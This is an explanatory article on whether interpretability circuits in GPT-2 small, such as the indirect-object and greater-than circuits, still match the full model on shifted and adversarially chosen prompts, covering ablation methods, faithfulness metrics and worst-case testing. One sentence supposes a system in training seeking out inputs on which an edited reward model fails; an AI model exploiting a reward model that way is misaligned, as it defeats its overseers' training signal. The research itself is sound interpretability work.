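# Do discovered circuits still explain a model on shifted and adversarial inputs?

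## What is a circuit, and how is it tested against the full model?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers propose performs a particular task. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Even a small language model such as GPT-2 small has over a hundred million parameters and performs many tasks. A circuit for one task, such as picking the right name to end a sentence, may involve a few dozen of the model's parts. If those parts do perform the task, a researcher can study them and ignore the rest.

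To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the model's output stays the same. They have mostly run this test on prompts generated from a few templates, usually the same kind of prompt they used to find the circuit. A circuit that passes may still give different outputs from the full model on other kinds of prompts, or on prompts chosen to make the two disagree. How strongly a pass supports the circuit depends on the details of the test.

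### Components, edges and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of the next steps that most circuit research now uses. Each token position has a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the results of all earlier layers.

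The components that read from and write to the stream are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head reads from the stream at some token positions and writes to it at another, and heads are the only components that move information between tokens. An MLP layer works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

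Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component can be split into contributions from the components before it. The model can therefore be treated as a graph whose nodes are the embedded input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the final output. An edge is the path by which one component's output reaches another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, which makes 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in the model's graph. The number is so high because every component connects to all the later ones, and because a head's three inputs are counted separately (queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and values, which determine what it copies).

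A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The whole graph trivially matches the model, so a circuit is informative only if it is small, and researchers balance size against accuracy. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov aimed for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance on the task.

### Running a circuit on its own

Researchers test a circuit by running the whole model and ablating everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those components' outputs with values that carry no information about the current prompt. They cannot run the circuit separately because its components depend on input from the rest of the model. The crudest method of ablation is to set the outputs to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average output of earlier ones, so zeroing can break a model even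 when the missing information did not matter.

Resample ablation avoids this by using outputs that the model really produces on some other prompt. It needs a clean input, which is the prompt to be explained, and a patch input, often the same sentence with the decisive word changed. (Many papers call the patch input "corrupted" or "counterfactual".) At the level of edges, the procedure has three steps:

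1. Run the whole model on the patch input and store the output of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean input, from the first layer upwards. Assemble the input to each component edge by edge: along an edge in the circuit, pass on what the earlier component has just produced; along any other edge, pass on its stored output from step 1.
3. Compare the resulting prediction with that of the untouched model on the clean input.

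Written out, the input to a component v is

Σ_u [ i_uv · z_u + (1 − i_uv) · z′_u ]

where the sum runs over the earlier components u, z_u is the output of u in the current run, z′_u is its stored output on the patch input, and i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if not. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean input; with none, it is the ordinary model on the patch input. In between, a component can send its current output to one neighbour and its stored output to another. Its current output may itself differ from what the untouched model would have produced, because some of its own inputs came from the patch run.

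Some studies use a coarser test that keeps all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, so information also passes along edges that aren't part of the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared this test with one that keeps only the circuit's own edges, on a task of copying token sequences. The coarser test made a circuit appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

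Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts, whereas resample ablation uses its value on a single prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) pointed out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both methods delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt calls for a name as the next word, the ablated components still supply the information that a name is due, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation would remove that information too, so the circuit would have to include the components that produce it. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance, where the only useful information one edge carried was token positions. The circuit needed that edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, because positions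 do not change from prompt to prompt. The correct circuit therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the set of prompts.

Researchers also use these interventions to find circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose ablation worsens the match with the full model by less than a chosen threshold. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), developed by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, estimates the effect of ablating each edge from gradients at several points between the patch input and the clean input. It then builds the circuit from the edges with the largest estimates.

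### Two measures of the match

Faithfulness is the general word for how closely the circuit, run in this way, reproduces the full model's output. Many studies measure it through the logit difference m, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the normalised form

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

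where C is the circuit, G is the full model and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 4 logits, the fully ablated model by 1, and the circuit by 3.4. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8. Some papers skip the baseline and report the plain ratio m(C) / m(G), which for the same numbers is 0.85, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

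A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model, and 0 means that it does only as well as the empty circuit. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push the full model away from the right answer, and it falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty one. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used the score for two purposes. Those looking for the components that help performance want a high score, while those trying to explain what the model does, including its mistakes, want a score close to 1 and should consider 1.3 as bad as 0.7.

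The logit difference compares only two tokens. KL divergence, the measure that Conmy and colleagues used in ACDC, compares the whole output distributions. If the model gives token t the probability p(t) and the circuit gives it q(t), the divergence is

KL = Σ_t p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

which is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Take a model that gives "Mary" a probability of 0.80, "John" 0.10 and "them" 0.10, and a circuit that gives them 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55. Both make "Mary" eight times as likely as "John", so the logit difference is the same (ln 8, about 2.08) and normalised faithfulness is a perfect 1. Yet the circuit's favourite answer is "them". The KL divergence registers this: 0.80 ln 2 + 0.10 ln 2 + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.55) comes to about 0.45. Its drawback is that it also counts differences that have nothing to do with the task, and that a value such as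 0.45 means little without a baseline to set it against.

### Three much-studied tasks

Most of the evidence on whether circuits still explain a model on shifted and adversarial inputs comes from a few tasks, three of which recur often. The docstring task uses a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers, and the other two use GPT-2 small.

| Task | Clean input | Expected continuation | Patch input |
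|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | The same template with three unrelated names |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any two-digit number above 32 | The same sentence with the start year 1701 |
| Docstring | A Python function with arguments path, mode, size, limit and owner, followed by documentation that describes mode, then size, then breaks off at the next entry | "limit" | A similar function whose documentation need not list the same arguments |

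Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied the second task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They found a circuit in which a group of attention heads carries the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers in the last third of the model raise the probability of later years. They measured performance as the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7%, compared with 72.7% when the circuit received the clean input and the rest of the model received the patch input. When only the circuit received the patch input, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model could not do the task without the circuit.

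IOI has the best-known circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that, on their account, carry out a simple algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record the first one's position, which signals that the name is repeated. Induction heads produce much the same signal less directly. They attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, which they can find because previous token heads have already marked that word as following "John". At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read the signal from the second "John" and pass it to the name mover heads, where it lowers the attention to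 both occurrences of the name. The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output, so with attention to "John" suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

The model also has negative name mover heads, which lower the correct name's logit, and backup name mover heads, which do little until the regular ones are ablated and then take over their role. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the regular name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

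Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with mean ablation, using averages over prompts with the same template but three unrelated names. These prompts keep the grammar but remove the repetition the algorithm depends on. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 87% of that. The test left all MLP layers intact, so the result is evidence for the choice of heads but tells us little about the rest of the network. The circuit did worse on a harder test, which removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether their logit differences stayed close. For most sets of heads they did, but a search for bad cases found sets whose removal left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference.

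The 87% also depends on the test method. When Miller and colleagues repeated the test but ablated edges instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit specifies. None of these variants is plainly wrong, although a circuit proposed as a set of edges should presumably be tested on edges.

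### Leaving the tested prompts

All these scores are specific to a discovery distribution, the set of prompts on which the researchers found the circuit, and to the patch inputs used with it. One way to test a circuit outside that distribution is to change the format or content of the prompts. Mueller and colleagues make a slight change in their private IOI test set, which uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) makes larger changes, with variants that have three people in the sentence instead of two, or a passive verb instead of an active one. The task stays the same in each case, but the model may not perform it in the same way.

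A tester can also keep the original templates and look for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most, rather than averaging over all prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They computed the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's outputs for a large sample of prompts and inspected those with the highest values. They found that the IOI and docstring circuits can fail on ordinary task prompts.

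The patch input can also change while the clean prompt stays the same. In the original IOI pairs, the two sentences have the same place and object and differ only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired any clean prompt with any patch prompt, so the activations patched into a sentence about a drink in a store might come from a sentence about a necklace in a park. The parts outside the circuit then supply the wrong object as well as the wrong names, so the circuit itself must carry any information about the object that affects the answer. If the circuit fails, it may lack something that the model uses. But the test may also require more of the circuit than its discoverers claimed, since they set out to explain how the model chooses between two names when the rest of the sentence is fixed.

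## Should a circuit match its model on average or on every input?

The mismatch between a circuit and its model on a prompt is the distance between their outputs, measured for instance by KL divergence. Researchers can hold a circuit to any of four standards for this mismatch, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What has to be small | What a pass allows one to claim |
|---|---|---|
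| Mean agreement | The average mismatch over a sample of prompts | The circuit accounts for the model's average behaviour on prompts drawn in this way |
| High percentile | The mismatch that, say, 99% of prompts stay below | A new prompt from the same source will exceed that level about once in a hundred times at most |
| Sample maximum | The largest mismatch in the sample | No tested prompt was worse, though an untested one may be |
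| Every input in a stated domain | The largest mismatch anywhere in the domain | The circuit and the model agree throughout the domain, to within the stated tolerance |

The choice of standard makes a large difference in practice. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired clean and patch inputs freely, the IOI circuit did badly even on average, and far worse in its worst cases. Over a million pairs, its KL divergence had a mean of 5.15, a 99th percentile of 9.25 and a maximum of 14.64. The figures for the greater-than circuit were 2.09, 4.23 and 5.31. If a model gave "Mary" a probability of 1, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean less than one in two million.

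Papers often say that a circuit "implements" a task. Readers may take this to mean that the circuit gives the same outputs as the model and reaches them by the same steps. If the two agree on every input in a domain, the claim about outputs is true for that domain. The claim about steps could still be false, because different methods can give the same outputs, as a lookup table and long multiplication do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). They argue that to establish a role, researchers should name the operation and derive predictions that competing accounts don't share. A good mean score alone establishes neither claim. It shows only that the circuit recovers most of the model's average preference for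 the right answer on the tested prompts.

### How an average hides failures

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3 on each of 100 prompts. A circuit scores 3.33 on 90 of them and 0 on the other 10, where it has no preference between the two names. Its mean is

(90 × 3.33 + 10 × 0) / 100 ≈ 3.00

so the ratio of the circuit's mean to the model's is 1.00. The circuit fails on a tenth of the prompts, and a slight excess on the rest makes up for it exactly.

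KL divergence is never negative, so it can't cancel in this way, and its mean is zero only if it is zero on every prompt in the sample. If the two names share all the probability in this example, the divergence is about 0.002 on each of the 90 prompts and 0.50 on each of the 10. The mean is 0.052, more than twenty times what it would be without the failures.

But the mean can hide a rare failure. If the circuit fails on one prompt in 10,000 instead of one in ten, the failures raise the mean KL divergence only from 0.00223 to 0.00228, which is too small a change to notice. The 99th percentile doesn't change. Even the maximum over a random sample of 1,000 prompts would usually miss the failure, because the sample has only about a one-in-ten chance of including a bad prompt. A low mean does rule out frequent large failures. With a mean of 0.00228, at most 0.5% of prompts can have a divergence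 of 0.5 or more, since a larger share would by itself push the mean above 0.00228.

### Scores for single prompts

Miller and colleagues showed that a published average can hide a lot of variation. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. For the IOI circuit, the score was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary", then "John") than when it came second, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio, but taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. For example, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the circuit's average to the model's is 0.89, but the average of the two ratios is 1.38.

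Even with the procedure fixed, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. When scores vary this much, a good average may come partly from very high scores offsetting very low ones, so they urged researchers to report the worst case as well.

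Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the variation between prompts is largely benign, because the extreme scores tend to occur where the model's own response is small. If the model prefers the right name by 4 logits and the circuit by 3, the ratio is 75%, but if the model prefers it by 0.005 and the circuit by 1, the ratio is 20,000%, even though the gap is about one logit in both cases. On one set of prompts used by Rai and colleagues, the fully ablated model scored almost the same as the full one, and resampling alone could change the estimate of a circuit's faithfulness by about 122 percentage points. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the normalised score is also unreliable on broad collections of questions such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A ratio is therefore a poor measure for a worst-case search, which would mostly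 find prompts with a small denominator.

But circuits also fail on measures that have no denominator. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the circuit picks the same name as the model. GPT-2 small picked the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit of Wang and colleagues had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right. It reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. On the other errors, the circuit gave the right answer, so it did not explain what the model had done. Because the model's errors are so rare, the circuit still agreed with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts.

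Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits from three automated methods. These methods try to match the model's full output distribution and don't reward correct answers, yet their circuits reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of the model's errors. Part of the gap between errors and correct answers could arise because a model's errors tend to be near-ties, which a small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice settings but persisted for every IOI circuit. One docstring circuit showed no such gap, reproducing only 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

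### Three statistical tests

A score of 0.87 or 0.956 also lacks a natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to supply one by turning three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. The test allowed a share of wins between 40% and 60%.
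- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the score of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's score. Any relationship means that information relevant to the task also flows outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any one edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. An edge that fails this comparison is unnecessary.

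They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. Another, the induction circuit, comes from a two-layer model and continues repeated sequences, such as by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
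|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None (identical scores) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful, because the paper's own appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges were significant. Still, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary.

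The equivalence test would fail the circuit in the 100-prompt example, which outscores the model on 90 prompts, but it ignores the size of each win. A circuit that scored 6 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half would pass against a model that always scores 3. The test would also fail a circuit that scored slightly worse than the model on every prompt, though for most purposes that circuit would be an excellent explanation. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data showed no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

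### Testing the explanation as well as the output

None of these tests checks claims about what each part of a circuit does. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and other researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests such claims by resampling inside the circuit as well as outside it. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The method then swaps activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable.

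Take a network that receives three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the two results. The third number and component C play no part. The test runs as follows:

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
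3. Replace B's activation in the same way, with a separately drawn input whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
4. Replace C's activation with its activation on any input at all.
5. Run D on this mixture, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

In a deeper network, the method works backwards from the output and repeats the swaps at every layer. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change. Ordinary resample ablation tests only the claim that certain parts don't matter.

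Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. On a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss after the labels are shuffled, two partial explanations preserved 88% and 84% of the performance, and a more detailed one that combined them preserved 72%. More detailed explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. The researchers also tested a simple account of induction in a two-layer model, in which a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This account preserved only 35%. The figure rose to 86% after they revised the account so that the head compares three consecutive tokens, and made some other changes.

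One of the authors later admitted not knowing how to interpret such percentages, for example whether an explanation that scores 50% is mostly right or basically wrong. Redwood Research also noted that the method can't test claims about inputs missing from the dataset or distinguish two features that always occur together in it.

Causal scrubbing usually compares average losses, so errors on different inputs can again cancel out. Suppose a network should report whether two bits differ but instead outputs the first bit, which is right on half of the four possible inputs. To test the false hypothesis that it outputs the second bit, the method swaps in random inputs with the same second bit. This makes the first bit, and therefore the output, random. The scrubbed network is still right half the time, so its average loss doesn't change and the hypothesis passes. Comparing the outputs input by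 input would reveal the error. Redwood Research proposed a stricter remedy, in which an adversary may make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most.

### How far the strict standard can reach

One reason to look beyond the average is that it depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs in the sample. The researcher sets those frequencies when writing the templates, and they needn't reflect how much each kind of prompt matters. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add that some processes seek out edge cases. If researchers use a circuit to edit a reward model (a network that scores another system's behaviour during training), the system being trained may find exactly the inputs on which the edit fails, however rare they were in the original sample.

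Rare disagreements between a circuit and its model can also reveal something about the model's ordinary processing. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would help the published IOI circuit reproduce the model errors it had missed, and added 63 head-and-position pairs. On fresh prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same form reached between 17% and 41%. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced what the added heads carried from the object word with information from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of 137 prompts. The published algorithm mentions only names, so it omits the object's influence, which sometimes decides the answer and which an average of 0.956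 did not reveal.

In the same result, the original circuit has 26 heads, but the additions needed to reproduce three-quarters of a rare class of errors make it much larger. The smaller circuit may be more useful to a reader who wants to know how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, provided that its limits are stated.

Requiring a circuit to match its model on every possible string doesn't make sense. Logit difference can only be measured when there is a right name and a wrong one, and a recipe or a line of code has neither. KL divergence works on any text, but a circuit that matched the model on every text would have to contain every component that ever affects the output. That is presumably almost the whole model, so it would no longer be a circuit for IOI. Restricting the test to "the task" doesn't help unless someone defines the task. Wu and colleagues found that different templates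 for the same task activate different circuits, and they doubt that a comprehensive circuit for a task is attainable because nobody can list every template. Miller and colleagues showed that even for a fixed set of prompts, the best circuit depends on which ablation the researcher chooses.

Part of this dispute disappears once the researcher states a domain. The claim then takes the form

d( M(x), C(x, x′) ) ≤ ε for every x in D and every x′ in P

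where D is the set of clean inputs, P the set of patch inputs, M(x) the model's output, C(x, x′) the circuit's output, d the measure of mismatch and ε the tolerance. This is a worst-case claim, but it says nothing about recipes or code, and a single counterexample from D and P refutes it. The average over D remains useful alongside it as a description of typical behaviour.

Such a domain can be small enough to check completely. One IOI template with 100 names, 8 objects and 10 places gives 100 × 99 × 8 × 10 = 792,000 prompts. With mean ablation the replacement values are fixed, so a researcher could run the circuit on every prompt. If the patch input can also be any of these prompts, there are more than 600 billion pairs, and the researcher has to rely on a sample or on a mathematical proof that covers many cases at once.

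Stating the domain D does not settle which inputs should be in it. If a circuit fails on sentences with three people, a researcher can exclude those sentences from D, and the narrower claim will be true. Its usefulness then depends on whether anyone needs to explain how the model handles the excluded sentences.

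## How are inputs found on which a circuit and its model disagree?

The simplest method is to draw many prompts at random, run the circuit and the model on all of them, and look at the prompts on which their outputs differ most. A researcher can also search for such prompts by changing a few words at a time and keeping the changes that increase the difference. For language-model circuits, nearly all the evidence so far comes from random sampling. Much of it comes from *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso), which examined the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits.

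### A million pairs of prompts

For each task, they generated 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 patch inputs by filling in templates with values drawn at random from fixed lists. They then crossed the two sets, pairing every clean input with every patch input. For each of the million pairs they computed

KL( M(x) ‖ C(x, x′) )

where x is the clean input and x′ the patch input. They reported the high percentiles and the maximum of these values. For the ten worst pairs in each task, they also listed the three likeliest next tokens according to the model and according to the circuit.

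A percentile measured in a sample may be lower than the true one, which would make the circuit look better than it is. To guard against this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add a safety margin e. To bound the p-th percentile from n independent samples, they sort the samples from low to high and take the one at position ⌈(p + e)n⌉, slightly further up than p itself would require (the brackets mean rounding up). The probability that this estimate is at least as high as the true percentile is

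Pr( estimate ≥ true p-th percentile ) = F_Binom( ⌈(p + e)n⌉ − 1 ; n, p )

where F_Binom(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. A "success" here is a sample that falls below the true percentile, which happens with probability p. The estimate can be too low only if at least ⌈(p + e)n⌉ samples fall below the true percentile, and the formula gives the probability that fewer do.

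For p = 0.99 and e = 0.005, the paper's table gives 1,049 as the number of samples needed for 95% confidence. The estimate is the value at position 0.995 × 1,049 = 1,043.8, rounded up to 1,044, in ascending order, which is the sixth-largest value in the sample. On average, about 10.5 of the 1,049 samples should lie above the true 99th percentile. The estimate is too low only if five or fewer do, which has a probability of about 5%. Estimating the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples. No number of samples gives a bound on the maximum, because the formula requires p + e to be below 1.

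The million crossed pairs are not independent samples, because each patch input appears in 1,000 of them. A single patch input that makes the circuit disagree strongly with the model can add hundreds of high values, and a fresh draw of 1,000 patch inputs might contain no such input, or several. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest treating the data as only 1,000 independent samples, though they consider this too pessimistic. On that assumption, there is 93% confidence that the true 99th percentile is below the sample's 99.5th. For the IOI circuit, the sample's 99.5th percentile is between 9.25 (the 99th) and 10.81 (the 99.9th).

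### The worst pairs

Like the IOI and greater-than circuits, the docstring circuit did badly on the crossed pairs, with a mean divergence of 3.91 and a maximum of 12.07. Three-quarters of the IOI pairs had a divergence above 4, so the IOI circuit failed on typical pairs as well as on the worst ones.

In the worst IOI pair, the clean sentence has Tiffany and Sean going to a house, where Sean gives a basketball to someone. The patch sentence has Samuel and Adam going to a garden, where Daniel gives a drink. The model strongly favored "Tiffany" for the clean sentence, while the circuit's three most likely answers were "them", "the" and "Daniel".

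Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst pairs involved romantic objects. They suggested that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when someone gives a kiss or a necklace. To check, they grouped all the pairs by object. "Kiss" and "necklace" did have especially high divergences in the tail, although some other objects and combinations of object and place did badly too.

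The list of ten is weaker evidence for the pattern than it appears. Six of the clean sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball, and all four kisses come from a single sentence about Erica and Justin. With eight possible objects and 1,000 clean inputs, each object occurs in only about 125 clean sentences, so a few unlucky combinations of names can dominate an object's tail. There is better evidence that the object matters in some way. In the extended IOI circuit of Zhang and colleagues, the added heads that read the object word alter the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. Inserting the altered signal into the original circuit alone reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which property of the object was responsible, so it is still a guess that romance is the relevant one.

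In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one patch input, a function called "image" whose arguments include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", which is not among the clean function's arguments. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found no broader pattern that they could confirm statistically.

The worst greater-than pairs have a simpler explanation. They combine a late start year in the clean input, such as 1694, with a patch input whose year always ends in 01. Only five two-digit endings are valid after 94 (95 to 99), compared with 98 after 01. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the valid endings, and the circuit's output resembles the model's output on the patch input, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. For a clean year ending in 50, which leaves 49 valid endings, it would be only ln(98/49), or about 0.7.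 Late years would therefore have the highest divergences even if the circuit had no special weakness on them.

But the outputs listed for these pairs fit neither that explanation nor the divergences recorded beside them. In all ten, the circuit's top answer is the same as the model's. For one pair with the start year 1788, the model's logits for its top two endings, 89 and 90, are 28.32 and 27.60, and the circuit's are 28.30 and 27.61. The recorded divergence is 5.13, which would ordinarily mean that the circuit gives the model's top endings less than a hundredth of the probability that the model gives them. Differences in the logits of other tokens could hardly account for so large a divergence. Similarly, one IOI pair has a recorded divergence of 13.50 although the circuit's top answer is the right name. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso obtained the listed outputs from a separate forward pass,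 so the two runs may have differed. Until someone resolves the conflict, the exact divergences for crossed pairs deserve less trust than those for the original pairing, where the listed outputs and divergences are compatible.

### Circuit failure or leaking patch input?

The answer "file" shows that words from the patch input can leak into the circuit's output. A high divergence could therefore mean that unrelated content has disrupted a circuit that would otherwise have matched the model.

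Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give three reasons for allowing unrelated patch inputs. First, the published account of IOI describes heads that detect, suppress and copy names, and none of these steps depends on the object or the place. Second, the model does not need the extra information that the test removes. Third, the patch inputs still follow the task's template. The first reason is strong if the question is which of the two names the model chooses. But the published account does not explain why the model answers with a name at all, and in eight of the ten worst crossed pairs the circuit's top answer was "them", which would be a natural ending for the patch sentence.

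For comparison, they repeated the evaluation with the original pairing. The two IOI sentences in a pair share their object and place, the two greater-than sentences share their event and century, and the two docstring functions differ only in argument names. They drew these million pairs independently, so the percentile bound applies to them directly.

| Task | Crossed: mean | Crossed: 99th percentile | Crossed: maximum | Original pairing: mean | Original pairing: 99th percentile | Original pairing: maximum |
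|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Mean disagreement is lower under the original pairing than in the crossed test, by 89% for IOI, 96% for greater-than and 65% for docstring. This suggests that most of the average disagreement in the crossed test came from patch inputs with unrelated content. But the wording of the template may have changed too. In all ten of the worst crossed IOI sentences, the two people are going somewhere, while in all ten of the worst sentences under the original pairing, they have "a lot of fun" there.

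With the original pairing, the greater-than circuit has no serious failures. In its worst case, the model's most likely ending after 1520 is 30 and the circuit's is 21, both of which are valid. The IOI circuit still has serious failures, but they now look like exceptions, since its maximum disagreement with the model is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, compared with under 6 in the crossed test. In the clean sentence of one pair, Jacob and Stephen have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with great confidence and gives "Stephen" a probability of less than one in 800.

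In all ten listed IOI pairs, the model picks the right name and the circuit picks the repeated one, which is the mistake the published algorithm should prevent. The clean and patch sentences have the same object, so mismatched objects can't be the cause. Names leaking from the patch sentence might still contribute in some cases, because "Jacob" also appears in the patch sentence of the necklace pair, but in most of the ten pairs the circuit's wrong answer does not appear there. Eight of the ten pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and the four kisses here come from four different sentences, so this list supports the pattern of romantic objects better than the crossed list does. Another possible pattern is the name "Rachel", which the circuit wrongly gives in four of the ten pairs.

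Zhang and colleagues provide a partial check on the crossed results. For resample ablation, they used patch sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, and let the object and place change too. They compared only which of the two names in the clean sentence scored higher. On prompts that the model got right, the published circuit chose the same name as the model 91.2% of the time, compared with 99.5% under mean ablation. So the choice between the names usually stays the same even with an unrelated object outside the circuit. The comparison with the crossed test is rough because they left all the MLP layers running, which makes their test easier.

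Under the same resampling, their extended circuit agreed with the model more often than the published circuit did. On a fresh set of prompts, agreement rose from 91.4% to 97.7% where the model was right, and from 40.9% to 60.9% where it was wrong. This suggests that some of the disagreement under resampling comes from components that the published circuit lacks. But adding any components to a circuit also leaves fewer to carry patch content, so the improvement does not fully separate the two explanations.

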